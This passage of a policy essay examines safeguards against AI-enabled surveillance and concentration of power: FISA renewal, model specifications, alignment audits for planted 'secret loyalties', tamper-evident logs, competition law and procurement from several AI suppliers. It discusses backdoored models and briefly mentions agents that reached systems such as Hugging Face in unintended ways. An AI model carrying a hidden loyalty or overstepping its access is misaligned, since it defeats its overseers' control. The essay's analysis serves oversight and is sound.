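The ban's prospects now depend on the renewal of a separate surveillance law, Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act. Section 702 lets intelligence agencies require American communications and cloud companies to hand over the messages of foreigners abroad, including those they receive from Americans. Reformers want any renewal to include the purchase ban and a warrant requirement for searching Americans' messages. An amendment to require a warrant failed in 2024 on a 212–212 tie, according to POGO's *FISA Reform Needs to Happen Now*. In April 2026 the House voted 235 to 191 for an extension without a warrant requirement,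 as Nextgov's *House passes 3-year FISA 702 extension* (2026) reports.

Section 702 then lapsed on 12 June, but the surveillance continued. A court had approved a year of collection in March, and the law lets collection continue until that approval expires (*The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute*, 2026). Some members of Congress now want to renew Section 702 through the annual defence bill. *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (Baratta, 2026) notes that the Democratic majority arriving in January would probably reform it. Those seeking renewal before then include two Democrats, Representative Jim Himes and Senator Mark Warner (Sledge, 2026, *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*).

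Privacy advocates fear that a Section 702 renewal, which could last at least 18 months, would make a purchase ban much less likely (Ball, 2026, *Congress is on the verge of enabling AI mass surveillance*). They are probably right, since the need for renewal is their main source of leverage.

### Usage policies and model specifications

Providers can forbid uses that the law allows, either in a usage policy that customers accept when they open an account or in a separate contract with a large customer. Anthropic's ban on the Pentagon using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans was a term of such a contract. A provider that catches a customer breaking its terms can close the account, as OpenAI did with the accounts it attributed to China. But providers usually can't see what a customer is doing when the model runs on the customer's own systems, so they can't catch violations there.

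A *model specification* is a document that describes how an AI system should behave, which the developer trains the system to follow. It is meant to make the system refuse forbidden requests even when nobody at the provider is watching. Forethought recommends specifications that require AI systems to follow the law and to refuse to help anyone get around a developer's security or insert secret loyalties into other systems. It also thinks government AI systems should not serve partisan interests. More tentatively, it suggests that fully autonomous weapons should never fire on a country's own citizens.

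Such a specification should rule out a request to investigate the opposition's donors for tax fraud. But if an official asks about one donor's company each day for two months, no single request looks partisan. Some misuse becomes visible only over many sessions, so Forethought recommends that developers also log how people use their systems and review the logs alongside each user's duties.

Strict refusals can also obstruct legitimate work. Researchers who develop tests for secret loyalties need models with such loyalties, and a system that refused to help train any such model would delay this research. Forethought proposes allowing the system to help if the work is logged or if several people approve it first, with more approvals for projects that use a lot of computing power.

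Refusals are also far from reliable, as Hussain's surveillance requests to ChatGPT showed, although many of those had lawful uses.

A specification also restrains customers more than it restrains the provider's own executives, who can rewrite it. Even if they do not change it, staff may have access to versions of the model without the usual refusals, and researchers often retrain models. Forethought wants companies to restrict and record access to unrestricted versions, with controls that even the most senior people cannot bypass. It also wants companies to publish their specifications, so that outsiders can see when one changes and test whether the model follows it.

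### Audits for secret loyalties

An *alignment audit* looks for hidden objectives, such as a secret loyalty, in a model that has passed its ordinary tests. Forethought thinks auditors need access to the model's internal workings, its training data, the code that produced it and that code's change history. This fits Lamerton and Roger's finding that checking the training data worked better than questioning the model. If a company won't give outsiders that much access, Forethought would next prefer that an internal team see everything and an external team see less. But the internal team would work for the executives who are most likely to have planted a loyalty.

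Auditors also need to know that nobody has changed the model since they examined it. A *hash function* can turn a model's weights into a short code, and changing even one parameter will almost certainly change the code. Several organisations can keep a copy of the code and later compare it with a new one, provided the company lets them compute the new one from the model it is really using. A matching code doesn't rule out a loyalty that the auditors missed, and each new version of the model needs a new audit.

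### Tamper-evident logs and whistleblowers

Hash functions can also protect a record of who searched a database. In a tamper-evident log, each entry has a code that depends on the one before:

$$h_i=H(h_{i-1},\,e_i)$$

Here $e_i$ is the log's $i$th entry, $H$ is the hash function and $h_i$ is the code for that entry. If a police officer looks up his former wife's car and then deletes the record of that search, entry 40, the codes after it no longer match the entries. His chief, who controls the whole log, could recalculate those codes. To limit this, the system could send its latest code to a court every evening, so the chief could secretly rewrite only that day's entries.

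Someone still has to read the log. If the police make 10,000 searches a month, 20 of them improper, and an independent reviewer examines 200 at random, the chance of picking at least one improper search is

$$1-(1-0.002)^{200}\approx 33\%$$

Over a year, this rises to about 99%, so the reviewer would very probably come across a long-running abuse. But a chief who misused the system only in the month before an election would have about a two-in-three chance of escaping notice. The reviewer also has to recognise that a search is improper, which is difficult if the officer has entered a plausible reason for it.

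Employees may notice activity that the log doesn't record, such as a search on a private copy of the data. Forethought recommends secure reporting channels and protection from retaliation as a last line of defence. These measures become less useful as AI replaces staff, because fewer people are left to report anything.

Forethought also suggests designing AI systems to alert independent parties when someone asks for help with a coup. This could partly make up for the loss of whistleblowers, but an AI system that reports on its users is also a sensing capability. The philosopher Seth Lazar told Ball that language models could "just as easily be snitches". A ruler who controlled where the alerts went could use them to find dissidents.

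### The White House accord

Six companies promised outside audits in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which they signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's name for AI.) They are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of checks:

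- controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and use
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
- an independent external auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board, which receives reports from the others and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

The accord set no deadlines, but in December the companies agreed to form the internal teams and hire the auditors by the 31st, and to have minimum standards in place by 31 January 2027. They will also "aim" for the board committees to meet by then. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that the auditors still have no deadline for finishing their work.

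The accord created no legal requirements. Trump called it "morally binding", while Amodei told reporters it was only "a start" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Each company hires its own auditor, who reports to the company's board, and the government has no penalty for a company that drops out. The accord mentions the possibility of turning its measures into law later.

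A more basic limitation is that neither the four layers nor the December commitments cover what a company or its customers may observe, so a company could pass its audit while supplying the software for a national surveillance system. The controls deal instead with dangerous capabilities, such as help with cyberattacks or biological and chemical weapons, and with models that access computer systems in unintended ways. They might have helped OpenAI to stop its agents before they reached Hugging Face. An auditor could also look for secret loyalties as part of checking a model's alignment.

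The officials responsible may have little interest in adding that. Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton chairs the task force that met the companies in December. One of the vice chairs is Emil Michael, who negotiated for the Pentagon in its dispute with Anthropic.

### Structured transparency

Most of these rules govern what a holder may do with data it already has. *Structured transparency* means designing a system to answer a permitted question without revealing the underlying data.

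A border agency, for example, wants to know how many cars cross each hour so that it can open enough booths. An ordinary system would store a photograph, number plate and time for every car, and these records would also show who travels abroad and how often. The agency could instead install a camera that counts cars on its own chip, deletes each image at once and sends out only a total, such as 412 cars between 8 and 9 o'clock.

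Even totals can reveal something. If an officer asks for the count up to 8:10 and then up to 8:11, and the answers are 57 and 58, exactly one car crossed in that minute. An officer who knew that a certain reporter was due at 8:10 could guess whose it was. The system can prevent this by answering only for whole hours, or by adding a small random error to each total. One common method chooses the error so that

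$$\Pr(\text{error larger than } t)=e^{-t/b}$$

The average error is then $b$ cars, in either direction. With $b=5$, the hourly total is wrong by about 1%, which makes no difference to staffing. Whether the reporter's car crossed changes the likelihood of any particular answer by a factor of at most $e^{1/5}$, or 1.22, so the officer learns very little. But if ten answers with separate errors all cover the same car, the factor could reach about 7, so the system also has to limit the number of questions.

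Some permitted questions are about individuals, such as whether any of 20 stolen cars has crossed. To answer this for the agency, the camera could compare each plate with a list of the 20, raise an alarm for a match and delete its record of every other plate. This would protect nearly every driver, but whoever controls the list could add the reporter's plate to it. The agency could require a judge to approve each addition, but that is an ordinary legal rule with the usual weaknesses.

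Drivers can't tell from the roadside whether a camera deletes its images. Independent engineers would have to inspect the software, record its fingerprint and make unannounced visits to check that the cameras still run the same version. The agency could abandon the arrangement with a software update.

### When the holder can change the rules

The main objection to all these measures is that the people who most need restraining can often change the rules. A police officer who stalks someone answers to a chief, a court and perhaps a reviewer, but a head of government may appoint the chief, control the legislature and decide which agencies a new law covers.

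Holders can often escape a rule without repealing it. Privacy International found that when the British government regulates AI, it still exempts intelligence agencies from many of the rules, and that those agencies use AI almost entirely in secret. The Defense Intelligence Agency avoided *Carpenter* by reading the ruling as not applying to purchased data. The Pentagon turned to other suppliers when Anthropic wouldn't drop its last two restrictions.

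Forethought accepts that a powerful leader could remove many safeguards on the way to seizing power, but still expects the safeguards to help. A government can't rewrite a contract without the provider's agreement, and other powerful people who benefit from a safeguard may resist its removal. Safeguards may also deter opportunists. Forethought also argues that leaders all have reason to agree on limits now, while they don't know who will be in a position to take over.

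The contract argument looks weaker since the Pentagon dispute, because a government that can't rewrite a contract can still punish the company for insisting on its terms. The argument about uncertainty works best before anyone has a clear lead, because a leader who already expects to win has much less reason to accept limits.

Rules can still slow a holder down and force it to act in public. The surveillance continued after Section 702 lapsed, but the heads of the American intelligence agencies had to write to Congress in November to ask for the law back, which gave their opponents a chance to demand a warrant requirement. A government that ignored the law would take a bigger risk, because the companies that hand over the data might refuse and some of its own officials might reveal what it was doing. Delay and publicity are much less useful where courts and newspapers obey the government.

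Limits on collection have one advantage over limits on use because nobody can reverse them retroactively. A new government could order border cameras to start storing number plates, but it couldn't look up who crossed last year.

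## Spreading the capabilities among more holders

A rule against tracking protesters limits how a company can use a city's cameras but leaves the company in control of them. Governments can also try to change who holds the cameras, networks and AI models, so that customers can leave a bad provider and no holder can act alone. They can block mergers, break companies up, make them open their systems to rivals, buy from several suppliers, build public alternatives or support open-weight models. Some of these measures spread sensing, some spread influence and some spread only access to AI models.

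### Mergers and breakups

Merger control lets a competition authority stop one company from buying another. Competition (antitrust) law also lets a court restrain a company that has abused a monopoly or order it to sell part of its business. These powers can keep sensing and influence capabilities divided among separate companies.

The biggest recent merger plan of this kind collapsed before any regulator ruled on it. SpaceX, which bought xAI in February 2026, spent part of the autumn negotiating a merger with Tesla. The combined company would have run Starlink, Grok and millions of camera-equipped cars. It would have needed clearance in the EU and China, according to *SpaceX-Tesla merger may need a 20% premium and EU and China clearance* (Dina, 2026). But on 7 December the companies announced that they couldn't agree on price and other terms, according to *Talks Fall Apart to Merge Tesla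 and SpaceX* (Landymore, 2026). Musk has 80% of the votes at SpaceX but only about 20% at Tesla, so he still needs the support of Tesla's other shareholders.

American regulators might well have approved the deal. A former Justice Department official said that the antitrust risks were real, but that regulators view "vertical" mergers as good for competition (Gold, 2026, *SpaceX-Tesla merger could face antitrust scrutiny*). Vertical mergers join companies at different stages of a supply chain, which can make the chain more efficient. They are also the most likely to combine sensing with influence. If a camera maker with 10% of its market buys an AI company with 10% of another, the Herfindahl-Hirschman index of market concentration stays the same in both markets, but the buyer can now run a whole control loop.

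Attempts to break up companies have fared worse. Judges found that Google had illegal monopolies in search and advertising technology but didn't make it sell either business, and Meta kept Instagram and WhatsApp (Goswami, *Google avoids another breakup*, 2026). The AI Now Institute counted the Google and Meta cases as "major legal wins" in 2025, which now looks premature. In the advertising case, which ended in September 2026, the judge limited how far Google can favour itself over rivals, according to Law360's *DOJ Ad Tech Judge Won't Break Up Google's Biz*. Trials against Amazon and Apple are still to come.

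Selling Instagram would have spread both sensing and influence capabilities, because a second company would have held Instagram users' data and decided what they see. Limits on Google favouring its own services restrain its influence but let it keep all its data.

Competition law can also obstruct agreements on safety. AI companies have asked Congress and federal regulators for an exemption that would let them slow development together. The administration dismissed the request in October, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. A narrow exemption might let companies coordinate the pace of development while still forbidding them to fix prices or pool customer data.

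### Opening Android to rival assistants

An *interoperability* rule requires a company to give rivals' products the same access to its system as its own products have. The most ambitious one for AI concerns Google's Android and comes under the Digital Markets Act, an EU law that puts extra duties on the largest platforms, which it calls gatekeepers. The European Commission's *Commission provides guidance to Google for AI interoperability on Android* (2026) announced the binding measures on 16 July.

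Google's own assistant, Gemini, can already do things on an Android phone that rival assistants can't. Wolters Kluwer's *Keeping the Gate* (2026) lists twelve features that Google must open to them. Among other things, a rival assistant will be able to:

- wake when the user speaks its name
- take a live stream from the microphone, camera and screen
- search data that other apps have stored on the phone
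- operate other apps for the user, for example to book a taxi.

This is nearly a control loop, so the decision spreads sensing and influence capabilities more directly than anything else governments have tried. Users should start to benefit in summer 2027, though Google has until August 2028 to open wake words.

However, five of the twelve features, including the stored data and the ability to operate apps, are available only to assistants that Google or a body it approves has certified. Google can also suspend an assistant if it has consistent evidence of severe and immediate harm to users. Wolters Kluwer points out that a condition such as being "adequately hardened against key agentic risks" is hard to test. The Commission had earlier told Apple that a gatekeeper couldn't decide which companies benefit from interoperability.

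Google argues that giving outside apps deep access to Android bypasses safety guardrails and risks a security catastrophe (Siddiqui, 2026, *Rival AI assistants could soon gain full access to Android features*). The danger is real, since an assistant that can read a user's messages and press any button could also empty their bank account. That justifies certification, but an independent certifier would be better than Google, which loses customers whenever a rival passes.

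A companion decision requires Google to share anonymised search data with rival search engines, including chatbots that offer search, from January 2027. This spreads sensing capabilities but not influence. Google can first assess whether a recipient poses serious security or data protection risks. The Commission may tighten the anonymisation later, and might need to, because AI agents have been good at identifying people from anonymous writing and film ratings.

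### Moving between clouds

*Data portability* is a customer's ability to take their data to another provider. On 8 December 2026 the European Commission made Amazon's and Microsoft's clouds the first to come under the Digital Markets Act. Both companies will have to let users export their own data continuously and in real time. They have six months to comply and risk fines of up to 10% of their worldwide turnover (Kirkwood, 2026, *AWS and Azure Face Scrutiny as EU Extends DMA Oversight*).

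Portability could shorten the time it takes to switch providers. The hospital whose backup lasts 6 hours, which faced 498 hours without its patient records, could cut that to 42 if it kept an up-to-date copy with a second provider and could move in 48 hours. Portability therefore weakens the influence a cloud provider has as a chokepoint, but it doesn't give anyone a new way to observe people.

Copying the data is often easier than adapting the software that uses it. The Commission found that proprietary technical features make it hard to leave either cloud. A hospital, for example, may have to rewrite software it built around one provider's database. Kirkwood notes that few of the law's other articles suit cloud services, and the Commission is still investigating how well the law can regulate them.

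### Separating sensors and networks from AI

*Structural separation* bars the owner of a network from selling services that depend on it. When the United States broke up AT&T in 1984, for example, it barred the new local phone companies from selling information services, a restriction that lasted until 1991. A modern version might let a company own street cameras or satellites, or sell the AI that interprets their data, but not both.

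Separation would make it harder for one company to hold both capabilities, so a camera operator who wanted to track a critic would need help from an AI company with its own staff and lawyers. Separation wouldn't necessarily create more holders of either capability.

No government seems to have ordered a separation like this in 2025 or 2026. The American attempt to split up Google's advertising business was probably the closest, and it failed. Forethought recommends "vertical disintegration" among AI developers, but SpaceX has been doing the opposite. In August it completed the regulatory steps for its $60 billion purchase of Cursor, an AI coding platform, according to SatNews' *SpaceX Finalizes Regulatory Procedures to Close $60 Billion Acquisition* (2026).

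The rule would also be hard to write. Many cameras now interpret images on their own chips, so the sensor and the AI are the same product. A camera company could sign an exclusive contract with an AI company and get most of the benefits of a merger, so the rule would have to cover contracts as well as ownership.

### Buying from several providers

A government can buy from several AI providers without passing a competition law. In July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. It has since excluded Anthropic, and having other suppliers made that easier. Buying from several providers reduces each one's influence over the government, but it also makes each one easier to punish.

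Forethought wants governments to buy military AI from several providers, so that a provider that had hidden a secret loyalty in its systems would control too few of them to stage a coup. It adds that the AI itself must come from several developers, because a single developer supplying every manufacturer might still subvert everything they make. It also suggests an off-switch that people can operate remotely without the AI's cooperation.

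A civilian ministry can have the same problem. Suppose an interior ministry pays one AI supplier to search street-camera footage for missing people and stolen cars. The supplier's software fails on 1% of days, the cloud it rents fails on 0.2% and the camera network fails on 0.3%. If these failures are independent, the ministry can't search the footage on about 1.5% of days, or about 5.5 days a year.

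The ministry then hires three suppliers, each of which can do the whole job. Their own faults would stop all three at once on only one day in a million. But they rent the same cloud and search the same cameras, so the ministry still can't search on 0.5% of days, or 1.8 days a year. Using three separate clouds would reduce that to 1.1 days a year, nearly all because of failures in the camera network.

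| Risk | One supplier | Three suppliers with the same cloud and cameras |
|---|---|---|
| A supplier's software fails | Searches stop | Another supplier takes over |
| A supplier withdraws | Finding a replacement takes months | Another supplier takes over |
| A supplier hides someone from the results | The ministry has nothing to compare them with | The other suppliers' results may expose it |
| The cloud provider cuts off the service | Searches stop | Searches stop |
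| The camera operator switches off the cameras | Searches stop | Searches stop |
| A thief breaks into at least one supplier, at 2% a year for each | 2% | 5.9% |
| Every supplier refuses an unlawful search, at 50% for each | 50% | 12.5% |

The ministry is much better protected against its suppliers, but it depends on the cloud provider and the camera operator as heavily as before. A failure at one provider can disrupt many services. According to Kirkwood, Microsoft's outage of 12 to 14 November 2026 affected government services, healthcare, schools and policing, among others.

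People on the street are worse off because three companies can now search for them. Thieves have more systems to break into, and a minister who wants to follow a critic needs only one of the three companies to agree. Comparing the suppliers' results is also much less useful if all three build on the same AI model. Before signing, the ministry should ask each supplier which cloud, model and data it relies on.

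### Public computers and satellites

Governments can also fund their own infrastructure. JUPITER, a publicly funded supercomputer in Germany, opened in September 2025 with about 24,000 Nvidia chips. Researchers can use it to train AI models without asking a large technology company for computing time. But xAI's Colossus site had roughly 200,000 chips that year, and JUPITER still depends on Nvidia. JUPITER also spreads access to models and the means to make them, rather than sensing or influence capabilities.

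Konwinski wants his research commons to have frontier-scale computing power, but accepts that its budget wouldn't match those of the largest private labs. He hopes that having less money would lead its researchers to ideas that richer labs overlook. He cites the internet as a precedent, because it grew from open protocols even though telecoms and computing companies had strong reasons to close it. The analogy is imperfect, because publishing a protocol costs almost nothing, while each new frontier model costs billions of dollars. So far, the commons exists only as a resolution that researchers made at a meeting in summer 2026.

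Imaging satellites can spread sensing capabilities among more holders, and communications satellites can spread influence. The EU's planned communications network, IRIS², is meant to make European governments less dependent on foreign operators such as SpaceX, whose Starlink network already has thousands of satellites. Under a contract the EU signed in December 2024, IRIS² would have about 290 satellites and offer full service around 2030, which is too late to help a government whose connection fails before then.

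### Open-weight models as a remedy

The developer of an open-weight model cannot withdraw or alter the copies that customers hold. In early December 2026, the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was only about three months behind the best closed models.

Few customers have used this freedom. Brookings' *From open internet to open intelligence* (2026) cites research by MIT and Georgia Tech in which closed models had about 80% of usage and 96% of revenue, although open models are often cheaper. Brookings blames lock-in, because developers build products around features that only one company offers. When OpenAI changed how applications could connect to GPT-3.5, hundreds of applications faced costly migrations. Lock-in probably isn't the whole explanation, since some customers want the best model available.

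Brookings argues that open models won't be enough unless newcomers can also get data and computing power. I think this is right, and it applies even more strongly to sensing and influence, because open weights give people access to models but not to a camera network, a satellite or an audience.

### Sharing models that are too dangerous to publish

Wide access also lets more people misuse a model, so Forethought proposes different degrees of sharing for different abilities:

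- Developers should make political and strategic skills public where possible.
- Hacking skills should go first to the people who secure critical systems, with several parties monitoring how they use them.
- Employees and outside auditors should get the skills needed for AI research, so that no small group can hide a secret loyalty that others are unable to detect.
- Few people should use weapons-design skills, and several government bodies should oversee them.

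If AI's strategic skills are too risky to make public, Forethought wants board members, auditors, legislators from several parties and trusted foreign officials to have the same access to them as the head of state and the AI company's executives. This is meant to let an opposition party use AI to spot and counter a president's AI-assisted plan.

Equal access to AI models may not be enough. Forethought points out that a few people could still have an advantage if they controlled most of the computing power. A president who can run a million copies of a model can do far more with it than an opposition party that can run only ten. A useful sharing rule would therefore also have to guarantee computing time.

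Forethought also advises against merging a country's AI developers into a single national project unless this is necessary to reduce other risks. Such a project might know far more than anyone else about hiding loyalties in AI systems, so outsiders would struggle to check its work. It would also have no competitors to push it to release its best models, and one security flaw could affect every system the government used.

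There are also good arguments for a single project, which could end the race between companies, spend more on safety and protect its models better from thieves. Forethought calls the balance complex. If a government does centralise, Forethought recommends letting several organisations sell access to the project's models, and having courts, legislative committees and ideally allied countries oversee the project.

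The case against a single project is convincing when the separate companies are truly independent, but weaker when one government can pressure them all, as the Chinese government can with the country's many face-recognition firms.

### Cost, security and state monopolies

Using several suppliers costs more than using one. If the interior ministry pays £20 million a year for searches, plus £10 million for each supplier it vets and connects, one supplier would cost £30 million, two £40 million and three £50 million. The second supplier would reduce the days without service from 5.5 a year to 1.9, but the third would reduce them only to 1.8. One main supplier and a tested backup may therefore be enough protection against outages. A third would be more useful for catching a supplier that alters its results, because with only two the ministry might not know which to believe.

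The ministry would need a second set of cameras on every street to stop depending on the camera operator. That would prevent about one more day of failure a year, but two companies would be recording everybody. Opening Android has a similar drawback, since other companies gain access while Google keeps its own. Unlike pedestrians, who can't choose who films the street, Android users can at least decide whether to install another assistant.

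Spreading capabilities among more holders is a better remedy for monopolies on influence than for monopolies on sensing. People can switch to a second satellite network or AI assistant if the first fails them, but a second company with everyone's location history is one more company that could misuse it. It is usually safer to collect fewer such records, or to let a court or auditor see how the holder uses them.

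Small holders may also have weaker security. A government can make them meet the same standards as large companies, but the expense could drive some of them out and leave the market as concentrated as before. The government could reduce that expense by paying for shared security testing or by not giving small holders copies of the data.

National systems raise a different problem because they can move a monopoly from a company to a state. A government that owns its cloud no longer has to fear an American company switching it off, but it also escapes a check on its own conduct. Microsoft could withdraw services from Israel's Unit 8200 because the agency was using Microsoft's cloud. If the recordings had been in a military data centre from the start, no company could have refused to store them, and journalists might never have learned of them.

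Joint ownership may help. If several countries have to agree before anyone can cut off a satellite network, one leader can't do it alone on impulse. The same requirement could delay the owners when they have a good reason to cut it off, such as an enemy using the network to guide its drones.
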